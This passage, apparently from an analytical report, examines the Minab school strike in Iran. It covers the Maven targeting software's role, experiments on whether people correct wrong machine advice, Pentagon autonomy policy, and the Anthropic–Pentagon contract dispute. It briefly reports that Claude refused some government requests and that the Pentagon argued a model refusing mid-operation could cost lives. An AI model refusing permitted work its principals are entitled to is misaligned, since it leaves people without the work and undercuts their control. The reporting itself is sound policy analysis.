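The order in which targets were struck may also have affected the death toll at Minab. Iran closed its schools within an hour of the first bombs on Tehran, so a strike on the second day would probably have hit an empty building. If Maven's ranking put the site on the first day's list, it may have contributed to the deaths even though it had nothing to do with the site's classification. This is an inference, because officials say Maven recommended the site as a first-day target but have not explained which rules or scores produced the ranking, or whether planners, who gave IRGC naval sites high priority anyway, would have chosen the same day without it.

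### Which checks would have worked

Another human approval at the end would probably have changed nothing. The target had already passed several reviewers, and their confidence in the military classification stayed high. Suppose five reviewers each have a 50% chance of noticing a wrong classification. If they check independently, the error gets past all five only about 3% of the time. If they all read the same database entry and trust it, the error may get past all five 50% of the time, as often as it would get past one. To catch the error, someone approving the Minab strike would have needed a source besides the entry, such as a recent photograph or an ordinary map.

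The military has an optional procedure called target vetting, in which staff check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone requested formal vetting. If vetting took place and missed the school, the procedure itself must have relied on the wrong record, which is a worse problem than a skipped step.

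A fresh image would have had a good chance of exposing the mistake, since the walls, the separate entrances and the pitch had been visible from space for years. The result would still depend on what the reviewer was asked to look for. A reviewer told to confirm that the buildings of an IRGC base are still standing might see the school's roof and say yes, and would be less likely to notice the pitch than one asked to list every sign of civilian use. The timing of the image also matters, because one taken on a holiday would show an empty yard.

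Linking the databases would have brought the 2019 note to the people preparing the target. Of the four checks, this is the only one that would have used a warning about this site. But the link alone would not have changed the classification. A busy targeteer could have missed the note if it was one remark among dozens, and even a careful one might have kept the site on the list if the note mentioned only new construction. The link would work better with a rule that a target comes off the strike list if there is any unresolved conflict about what the site is, and stays off until a named person settles it.

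An automatic date warning is the easiest of these to build, and something like it seems to have existed already. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* says such platforms can flag the age of data and prompt staff to get newer images, and argues that using old data would suggest the system was not set up properly. CNN's sources describe a different failure, in which commanders went ahead despite the warnings. If commanders can bypass warnings for the whole list at once, the warnings do little to protect any one site on it.

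The re-vetting might not have taken long. If, for example, 600 of the 1,000 records were more than five years old and each needed half an hour, the work would take 300 hours, or about two working days for 20 analysts. Staff could also have started with buildings likely to contain many people and left radar masts until last. If commanders had no time even for that, they could have postponed the targets that nobody had rechecked and struck the others on schedule.

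A search of public information would have taken even less effort. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, according to Semafor, and some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare targets with services such as Google Maps. If the software finds a conflict, it should alert a person instead of deleting the target automatically, because an enemy could protect a missile depot by registering it as a kindergarten. At Minab, a person who received the alert would have found the painted walls and the pitch in the satellite images.

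### What Palantir is said to have added

After the strike, Palantir reportedly added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target. They are meant to find facts that would disqualify the target and to flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. Some Centcom staff had believed the software already did something very similar.

The new functions can help only if they have access to the right data. If the tool that held the 2019 note still has no link to Maven, the software can't detect that the note contradicts the target database. It might detect a contradiction between the database and a recent image, but nobody has published a test of how often it does. A fair test would use old records of places whose use has since changed, such as barracks that became clinics, and count how many the software flags. It would also count false alarms, since staff who get 300 useless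 warnings in a night will start to bypass them.

The functions could also make staff more dependent on the software. People may have relied on a nonexistent check before the strike, and may now rely on one that misses, say, a fifth of the outdated records. To avoid this, Centcom would have to tell its staff how often the check fails and keep some reviewers who examine targets without seeing its result.

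### The unreleased report

The investigators gave their findings to Centcom in April 2026. An official told CNN that the need to examine failures going back years had caused the further delay. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom and ordered the inquiry, told Congress in May that he was committed to transparency. By the autumn, officials said the report had been nearly complete for several months.

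In October, sources told Bloomberg that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, but had not settled the timing, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Hegseth said on 20 October that the investigation was continuing and that the results would come out when the time came, according to *Хегсет* (2026) by the Russian state agency RIA Novosti. By early December, there was still no sign of a public release.

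In March, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth about Maven's part in choosing the target. The Pentagon declined to answer publicly because the investigation was under way. Lawmakers demanded the findings again in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). More than 70 Democrats sent another letter on 8 October, and a week later Senator Kirsten Gillibrand called the delay "disgraceful".

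Both chambers have also tried to use the annual defence policy bill to press the Pentagon over its investigation. The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. That deadline is weak because the Pentagon decides when the investigation is complete and could keep it open indefinitely. The House committee's version also would not require the report to be published.

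The Senate's draft would put more pressure on the Pentagon by restricting Hegseth's travel spending until the department hands over the information (Stassis, *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing*, 2026; ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). Neither provision was law by 2 December, when negotiators were still working on the final bill (Common Dreams, *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*).

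Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and have promised close oversight of the Pentagon, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). From January 2027, their committee chairs will be able to demand records beyond the finished report. The target file would be particularly useful, including the dates of its images, the names of those who approved the target, and any warning that someone dismissed.

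## Experiments on whether people correct a machine's advice

Experiments can show how often people catch a machine's mistakes, because the researchers know which advice is wrong. This is rarely possible with accounts from the field. For example, nobody has published how many of the targets that Manson's artillery targeter accepted were mistakes. The Air Force's DASH experiments mostly compared machine plans with human ones, which doesn't show whether a person would correct a bad plan.

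### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones. Participants learned to compare features such as the shape of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft without a time limit and found out after each one whether they were right. In each of the next ten rounds, they had only seven or ten seconds, and part of the aircraft was hidden.

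After giving a first answer, participants usually got a recommendation from a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still being tested and trained. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right. Participants could then keep their answer or change it.

Participants changed their first answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice was random and each question had two possible answers, so it would have contradicted about half of all first answers, however accurate the participants were. They therefore probably switched in nearly half of the rounds where the advice disagreed with them.

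The chance of switching after AI advice first rose with people's knowledge of AI, then fell. It was an estimated 20% for people with the least knowledge, experience and familiarity, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to beginners' overconfidence. In their explanation, people who know a little about AI trust it too readily, while people who know more also know how it fails.

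The left side of this curve is better supported than the right. Three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 people answered both factual questions about AI correctly. The 16% figure therefore depends on a small group. Switching could also be the correct choice, since half of the advice was right.

### The same test at West Point

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They measured errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which the picture showed enough to work out the right answer.

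| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same error, as a share of trials with wrong AI advice (regression estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The two rates for following wrong advice measure the same mistake against different totals. Cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), but the AI was right in about half of those trials, so the mistake was impossible there. The regression, a statistical model that also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI, leaves out the trials with correct advice, which roughly halves the total and doubles the rates. The higher rates are more useful to a commander who wants to know what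 happens when the software is wrong.

Even these figures may be too low. The number of trials suggests that they include cases where the AI agreed with a participant's wrong answer, so the participant had no correct answer to abandon. If the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as they were during practice, they gave up a correct answer in about 11% of the cases where the AI contradicted it. The same calculation gives about a third for the public.

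The figure of about 45% for rejecting correct advice is much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues say they analyzed only advice that contradicted the first answer. But 236 cadets completed five easier rounds each and got AI advice in 44% of all rounds, which comes to about 519 trials, close to the 516 they report. It looks as if they counted every trial with AI advice. A cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, saw that the AI agreed and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

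On that reading, cadets got correct advice in about 258 trials and switched in about 29 of them. If 23% of their first answers were wrong, they needed the advice in only about 59 trials and took it in roughly half of those. The estimate is rough because the cadets may have done worse when timed than during practice. It still suggests some reluctance to accept good advice, but far less than the headline figure implies. The nearly equal percentages for cadets and public are therefore poor evidence that the two groups were equally averse to AI.

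Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI helped the cadets resist wrong advice. This is plausible, because slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while among the public, those who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points. But the cadets were also much better at the task, which might explain their resistance too. The public scored 52% in practice, hardly better than guessing between the two possible answers, and someone who is guessing has little reason to reject advice. Practice scores did not predict errors in the regression, which counts against this second explanation, though five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

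Another problem is that the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little, partly because recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. This is a good reason to treat the groups' first answers as comparable, but a weaker reason to treat their willingness to follow an AI as comparable.

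Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited volunteered, and they were future officers rather than serving targeters. They typically spent 12 minutes on the survey, under no threat and with no lives at stake. The experiment also could not test errors of omission, which some Centcom staff may have made before the Minab strike.

### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found people much easier to sway. Participants saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile.

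When the robot disagreed, 135 people, mostly students, reversed their identifications 58.3% of the time. In a second experiment, 423 people online did so 67.3% of the time. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. When the robot disagreed, participants' accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second, below the 50% expected from guessing.

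These results differ from West Point's partly because Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements. Participants in the easier aircraft rounds could also check the wings and tail against a guide, while the robot's partners had only a fading memory of a symbol. A human appearance made little difference, since a plain machine that gave its advice in a text box still changed people's minds 65% of the time.

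Giving way to the robot was partly reasonable, since someone who is unsure and has a more capable partner should often listen to that partner. In the first experiment, people who reversed an answer had rated their confidence in it at about 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for people who kept theirs. Online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. The mistake was to assume that the robot was capable when nothing had shown that it was.

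Participants were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests bad advice may be less likely to lead people to launch a strike than to decide against one. But the participants were students and members of the public, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task did not resemble real military target identification.

Software may have little effect on people's decisions when they can see the answer for themselves. In 2024, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues put people in simulated battlefield scenes and asked whether they would shoot (*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*). Some scenes had AI labels on the objects and people in view. In fairly simple scenes, where participants were confident in what they saw, the labels had no significant effect on their choices,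 good or bad. Labels could still matter in fog or on a blurred thermal image, where an army would have more reason to use them.

### Soldiers and a replica targeting tool

The largest military experiments suggest that personnel trust AI too little. *Black Box Warfare*, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July 2026, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real targeting system and tested how it affected decisions to strike. Their abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

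Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. He reports no evidence of automation bias, but urges caution because this is a single study with clear limitations.

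These participants were much more like the people who use such systems than students are, and the replica made the task more realistic. The result is therefore serious evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer recommends. But preferring human intelligence is a mistake only if the software's information is at least as reliable.

Soldiers who are wary of software can still miss its mistakes. Suppose they approve 80 of 100 strikes based on human intelligence but only 70 of 100 based on software. If ten of the software's 100 targets are wrong, the soldiers may have approved all ten.

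The result also doesn't disprove the officers' accounts of hurried reviews in Gaza. Soldiers in an experiment can consider a recommendation seriously with no superior demanding more targets. An officer who distrusts the software may still approve its recommendations if the unit expects it.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

One proposed remedy is to make reviewers commit to an answer before the software shows its own. Holbrook and colleagues suggest giving people time to deliberate before they see the advice, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced overtrust, but they did not test their suggestions on decisions to kill.

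Every participant gave an answer and rated their confidence in it before the robot gave its own, yet most reversed their answer when the robot disagreed. Participants in the aircraft experiments also answered first. None of these studies included a group that saw the advice from the start, so they cannot show whether answering first helped, and people might have done even worse without it.

Some future officers changed their minds even about a moral question. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked with a robot or human adviser for three months. They then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. After choosing, they received advice to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing more civilians. Thirty of the 62 changed their answer, including 49% of those with the robot and 48% of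 those with the human.

When the adviser then argued for protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. Sixteen of the 30 ended with the opinion they had started with. The dilemma has no agreed right answer, so the experiment cannot measure automation bias, and it had no group that reconsidered without advice. Still, the results suggest that people are easily moved from a recorded first opinion, and that commanders may give too much weight to the latest argument they hear. Tossell and colleagues recommend showing competing values together.

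Deciding first also takes time, and it is hard to do when the software's job is to find what people have overlooked, because an analyst cannot give an opinion on a vehicle nobody has noticed. A practical compromise would be for the software to mark the vehicle without a class or score. The analyst would write down what it appears to be, and only then see the software's answer, such as "armed pickup, 0.62".

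### Giving people reasons to trust or doubt

In the Israeli experiments, more information about the basis for a recommendation made people more willing to follow the software. The researchers say it also made them evaluate the recommendation more thoughtfully. Greater willingness to follow the software would be an improvement if the details helped people tell good recommendations from bad ones, but people would also approve more wrong targets if the details only made every recommendation look more convincing.

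Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review of automation bias research, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to question the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. When a model flags a vehicle as armed, a link to the original video would probably be more useful than a sentence explaining why the model flagged it.

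A warning about the software's limits can affect behaviour. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, but in only 4.6% when it described the adviser as still being trained. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of good judgement, and the cadets did respond sensibly to what they had been told.

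But the advice was right or wrong at random however the adviser was described, so the cadets were more open to an adviser that was no better. Such a label would help an army only if the testing behind it resembled the current mission. Neither the aircraft nor the robot experiments tested a separate uncertainty score for each recommendation, so they don't show whether people would use one well.

The 2023 experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes without it, and carried them over to ambiguous cases. An analyst who has spent months with a faulty detector may therefore be a poor independent check on it, even with the software turned off. A unit could keep some analysts away from the software's output and compare their answers with everyone else's.

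### A thousand recommendations

A reviewer can accept a wrong recommendation or reject a correct one, and a measure that reduces one kind of mistake may increase the other. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and a reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones but rejects 10% of the correct ones.

| | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50 wrong recommendations | 20 | 30 |
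| 950 correct recommendations | 855 | 95 |

The reviewer lets 20 errors through and discards 95 good recommendations. Review lowers the share of errors among approved recommendations from 5% to 2.3%. But about three out of four rejected recommendations are good, and an impatient commander could cite that figure to argue that the reviewer is just getting in the way.

The reviewer makes 885 correct decisions, while someone who approved everything without looking would make 950, which would support the commander. But the total is a bad way to judge the review if the recommendations are for strikes, because wrongly approving a strike on a family's home is far worse than taking a second look at a real missile launcher. The commander would have a point about routine truck repairs, where both mistakes may be about equally serious.

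The review takes 50 hours if each recommendation gets three minutes. Spending less time on each one can change both error rates, sometimes in opposite directions. The rates below are invented because the experiments did not measure them for a reviewer working through a long queue.

| Review | Total time | Wrong ones caught | Correct ones rejected | Errors let through | Good ones discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
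| Three minutes each | 50 hours | 60% | 10% | 20 | 95 |
| 30 seconds, approves when unsure | About 8 hours | 20% | 2% | 40 | 19 |
| 30 seconds, rejects when unsure | About 8 hours | 80% | 40% | 10 | 380 |
| Ten minutes, with an independent source | About 167 hours | 80% | 4% | 10 | 38 |

Two equally hurried reviewers can thus produce opposite results, and which way they lean may depend on their superiors. Reviewers who must explain every rejection will tend to approve, while those who expect punishment for one bad strike may reject hundreds of good targets. Only the ten-minute review improves on both original figures, and it needs the independent source as well as the time, because ten minutes spent looking at the same blurred picture might achieve little.

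A long queue can also wear people out. Wood and Rebera argue that armed forces should treat judgement as a limited resource. If the reviewer's catch rate falls from 60% to 30% halfway through the queue, and the errors are evenly spread, the reviewer lets through about 27 errors instead of 20. Shorter shifts would help if there are enough people to take over.

Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found more automation bias when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If an improved system makes only five errors in 1,000 recommendations, and the reviewer, who rarely sees an error, catches just one, four get through instead of 20. The improvement is still worth having, but the reviewer now catches far fewer errors than the presence of a human check might suggest.

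A second reviewer could check the 875 recommendations that the first one approved. With the same error rates and fully independent judgement, the second would catch 12 of the remaining 20 errors and miss eight, but would also reject about 86 more good recommendations. Together, the two reviewers would discard about 181 good recommendations. The extra check would take almost 44 hours, and it might catch almost none of the remaining errors if both people relied on the same outdated file.

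Spending more time on doubtful recommendations could work better than giving every recommendation the same time. Suppose the software can identify 200 doubtful recommendations that contain 40 of the 50 errors. The reviewer spends ten minutes checking each of these against an independent source, and one minute on each of the other 800. If the rates for the ten-minute review apply to the first group and those of the hurried, approving reviewer to the rest, 16 errors get through and about 22 good recommendations are lost. The work takes 47 hours, three fewer than the original review. The gain depends on how well the software identifies doubtful cases. If an old database entry leads it to classify a school as a military target with high confidence, the school will be among the 800 that get only one minute of review.

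A unit has to keep records to find out which of these figures resemble its own. *AI for Military Decision Making*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that units document system flaws and user mistakes. Approval logs alone won't reveal errors that nobody noticed. A unit could add old cases with known answers to a training queue, including some with wrong recommendations, and count how many right and wrong recommendations its reviewers approve and reject. It should do this at the beginning and end of a shift, and at the speed it expects in war.

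## American rules and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppose Maven Smart System suggests a warehouse as a target to an analyst at U.S. Central Command, who has two minutes, one satellite image, a database entry and a score. After Minab, one would want this analyst to have more time, a source that doesn't depend on the database, and the authority to reject the target. The law of armed conflict already obliges the people involved to do everything feasible to verify the target. American rules on military AI could add more specific duties, so the question is what each of them would require of this analyst.

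### Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the department revised it in January 2023. Its central requirement is that developers design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that the people in charge of them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

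The directive does not define "appropriate", understandably, since no single standard would suit both a ship's crew who may have seconds to stop an incoming missile and planners who may have weeks to study a bunker. But such a flexible word is hard to enforce. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing the chance to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 text. CNAS (2023), a Washington research institute, notes in its annotated copy that the phrase has been central to the American position in United Nations discussions, so changing it would have been a significant step.

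The requirement is also about design, so a weapon with a clear display and a working cancel button could satisfy it even if the unit using it gives operators no time to look at the display. According to the U.S. Department of War, a separate provision requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons to do so "with appropriate care" and to follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. That provision comes closest to the analyst's situation, but it doesn't settle whether two minutes is enough.

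The directive requires rigorous testing of a weapon's hardware and software, and the weapon must perform well under realistic conditions. According to an article from DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme, senior officials must also review some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets that an operator has selected, normally does not need this review.

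Software that only recommends targets largely falls outside the directive, which excludes unarmed platforms and systems "that are not weapon systems". The directive's tests apply to a missile with a vehicle detector built into it, but not to the same detector when it draws boxes on an analyst's screen, even though the analyst's click may send a missile to the same vehicle. The Pentagon has other policies on AI, but this directive places no requirements on the analyst.

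Maven can pass an approved target straight to a launcher, which makes the boundary between decision support and weapons hard to defend. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the kill chain itself as a weapon system. Testers could then examine how a database record becomes a target nomination and how a nomination becomes a fire order. For example, before a war with Iran, they might have planted an outdated record and checked whether anyone caught it.

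Developers change this kind of software every few weeks, so if each update needed senior approval, soldiers could wait months for a fix for a detector that had stopped working in fog. A narrower rule might require senior review only for major changes to the functions that nominate targets, rank them or send them to weapons.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. It ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No revised version seems to have become public by early December, so it is unclear whether the directive will keep its phrase about human judgment.

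The memorandum also orders faster adoption of AI and reverses several oversight requirements from the Biden administration, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revised autonomous weapons policy sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited people's ability to exercise judgement. He also asked about targeting recommendations, which the 2023 text barely addresses.

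Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tighter definitions because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. Clearer terms would help a developer work out which review a weapon needs, but they would help the analyst only if one of them covered software that recommends targets.

### Anthropic's contract and its two limits

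In 2024 the Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude in connection with military operations, according to the court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, and made similar awards to Google, OpenAI and xAI.

Anthropic loosened its terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions. These covered "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to a later court opinion described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

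Both limits allowed decision support in which a person made the decision. The analyst could have asked Claude to summarise what was known about the warehouse, accepted the answer and approved the target without breaching either limit. Even a quick approval would have complied, because the limits set no minimum amount of time or evidence. They would have applied if somebody had connected Claude's output to the launcher with no approval in between.

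Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, describes the terms differently. On 20 November 2026 he told CNBC that they rule out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A ban on battlefield management would cover much of decision support. Michael may have meant Anthropic's ordinary commercial terms, or how he expected the company to interpret its two limits. American forces used Claude in the Iran war even after talks with the company had collapsed, which is hard to reconcile with such a broad ban.

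But his worry about interpretation has some basis. The government gave the court evidence that Anthropic had once claimed a potential operation would violate its terms, according to the law firm Steptoe's analysis, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Even with only two short prohibitions, a company and a military can disagree at length about what counts as autonomous.

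### From "any lawful use" to a ban

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). On 24 February, he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until 27 February to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the company wanted assurances against the two uses and that the government rejected any restrictions. But the Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose (NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*). The dispute was therefore more about who may decide how Claude is used than about any announced plan.

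A contract term allowing "any lawful use" would add nothing to the analyst's existing legal duties. Those duties are significant, since an attacker who skips a feasible check breaks the law, but the people who approved the school in Minab as a target were already bound by them.

The government's response went well beyond ending a contract. On 27 February and 3 March, Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally given to companies with ties to foreign adversaries. They also ordered all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) summarises these measures. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove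 Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to bring cases in two courts. It filed its California complaint on 9 March, according to TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026). It filed the other case directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In its brief there, Anthropic (2026) noted that Hegseth's formal determination was dated 3 March but did not reach the company until 19 March.

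In the first decisions, the California judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March, and on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to pause the other. Its judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having a court manage how the Pentagon gets AI in wartime, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

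In August, Lin ruled for Anthropic. She found that the designation violated the company's freedom of speech and that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example" of it. She also called the administrative record behind the government's actions slim.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. This ruling can coexist with the California one because the two cases involve different laws. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the law in the Washington case covers the same kind of risk from "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority therefore did not need to find that Anthropic meant harm. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the second law also required malicious intent.

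The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority also cited times when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had later resolved those problems.

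This reasoning could apply to other suppliers, since all developers train their language models and most models refuse some requests. Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing by the full court on 13 October, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the petition on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question broad enough to need the full court (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to rehear the case because the court has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

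The second designation remains in force for now, and contractors must follow any Pentagon instructions to remove Anthropic's products from their defence work (National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*). Michael said in November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

### What the other suppliers accepted

OpenAI, SpaceX and Google now have agreements covering classified networks. When OpenAI announced its deal at the end of February 2026, it said the Pentagon could use its models for all lawful purposes. The agreement ruled out letting the models independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The effect of this limit depends on what the policy requires, and Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each engagement. Like Anthropic's terms, the limit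 does not apply when an analyst approves a target the models suggest.

Suppliers may also find it harder to act on their own concerns. According to Small Wars Journal, NSPM-11 requires contracts to prevent them from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* adds that officials must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, as far as the law permits.

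The rule that suppliers need permission to disable a system protects troops from losing their software in the middle of an operation. But if a supplier discovered that an update had made its model drop low-confidence reports from summaries, analysts might keep using the faulty summaries while the supplier waited for permission to switch the model off. A contract could address this by requiring the supplier to warn every user immediately, whether or not the system stays on.

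### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument is that elected officials, not software companies, should set the limits on military AI. If Congress wants to ban a type of weapon, it can pass one law that applies to every supplier. If each supplier writes its own limits, a headquarters with five models may have five sets of rules, and an officer planning an operation may have to call a company to find out what is allowed. The Pentagon also told the court that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

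Anthropic's best argument is that current models are not reliable enough to select and kill people without human approval. A helicopter manufacturer also limits how its product is used when it sets a maximum load, and nobody accuses it of making military policy. Anthropic has probably seen more of Claude's failures than its customers have.

Two judges on the D.C. Circuit panel made a similar point while questioning Anthropic's case in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as saying the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work" and Judge Neomi Rao as calling it "a fundamental black box". They offered this as a reason for the Pentagon to distrust Claude, but it is at least as good a reason not to let such a model fire weapons by itself.

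The reliability argument is weaker for surveillance, because Anthropic would presumably still object if a model became very good at sorting through Americans' messages. That objection rests on a judgement about rights, and the Pentagon can fairly say that Congress and the courts should make it. Anthropic can answer that a company doesn't have to sell a product for every legal purpose.

The Pentagon can insist on its terms and buy from someone else, and Anthropic can decline the business. But according to Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, the Pentagon turned to a rarely used law instead of ending the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. Democratic control of the military is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a much weaker reason to forbid a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

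Neither the Pentagon's position nor Anthropic's would help the analyst much. The Pentagon wants to be free to use the software in any lawful way, and Anthropic's limit on weapons applies only when no person decides. Both positions allow an analyst to have only two minutes to decide and to rely on a wrong database entry.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has considered rules that relate more closely to the analyst's work. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers under Directive 3000.09. This helps lawmakers see when the Pentagon waives a review of an autonomous weapon, but it doesn't affect software outside the directive.

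The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the fiscal 2027 act, which it finished on 10 June 2026. According to Liang, the draft would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" and systems to enable commanders and operators "to exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

The first of these phrases closely resembles the directive's wording, but its verb imposes a stronger duty. The directive requires developers to design weapons so that people can exercise judgement, while the draft would require the Pentagon to make sure that they do. A commander who gives an analyst nine seconds per target could comply with the directive but would clearly fail the draft's requirement. "Appropriate" would still need a definition, though the committee adds several more specific requirements.

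| Requirement in the Senate draft | What it could do for the analyst |
|---|---|
| People can supervise the system and intervene or stop it | Offer a way to call off a mistaken strike after approval |
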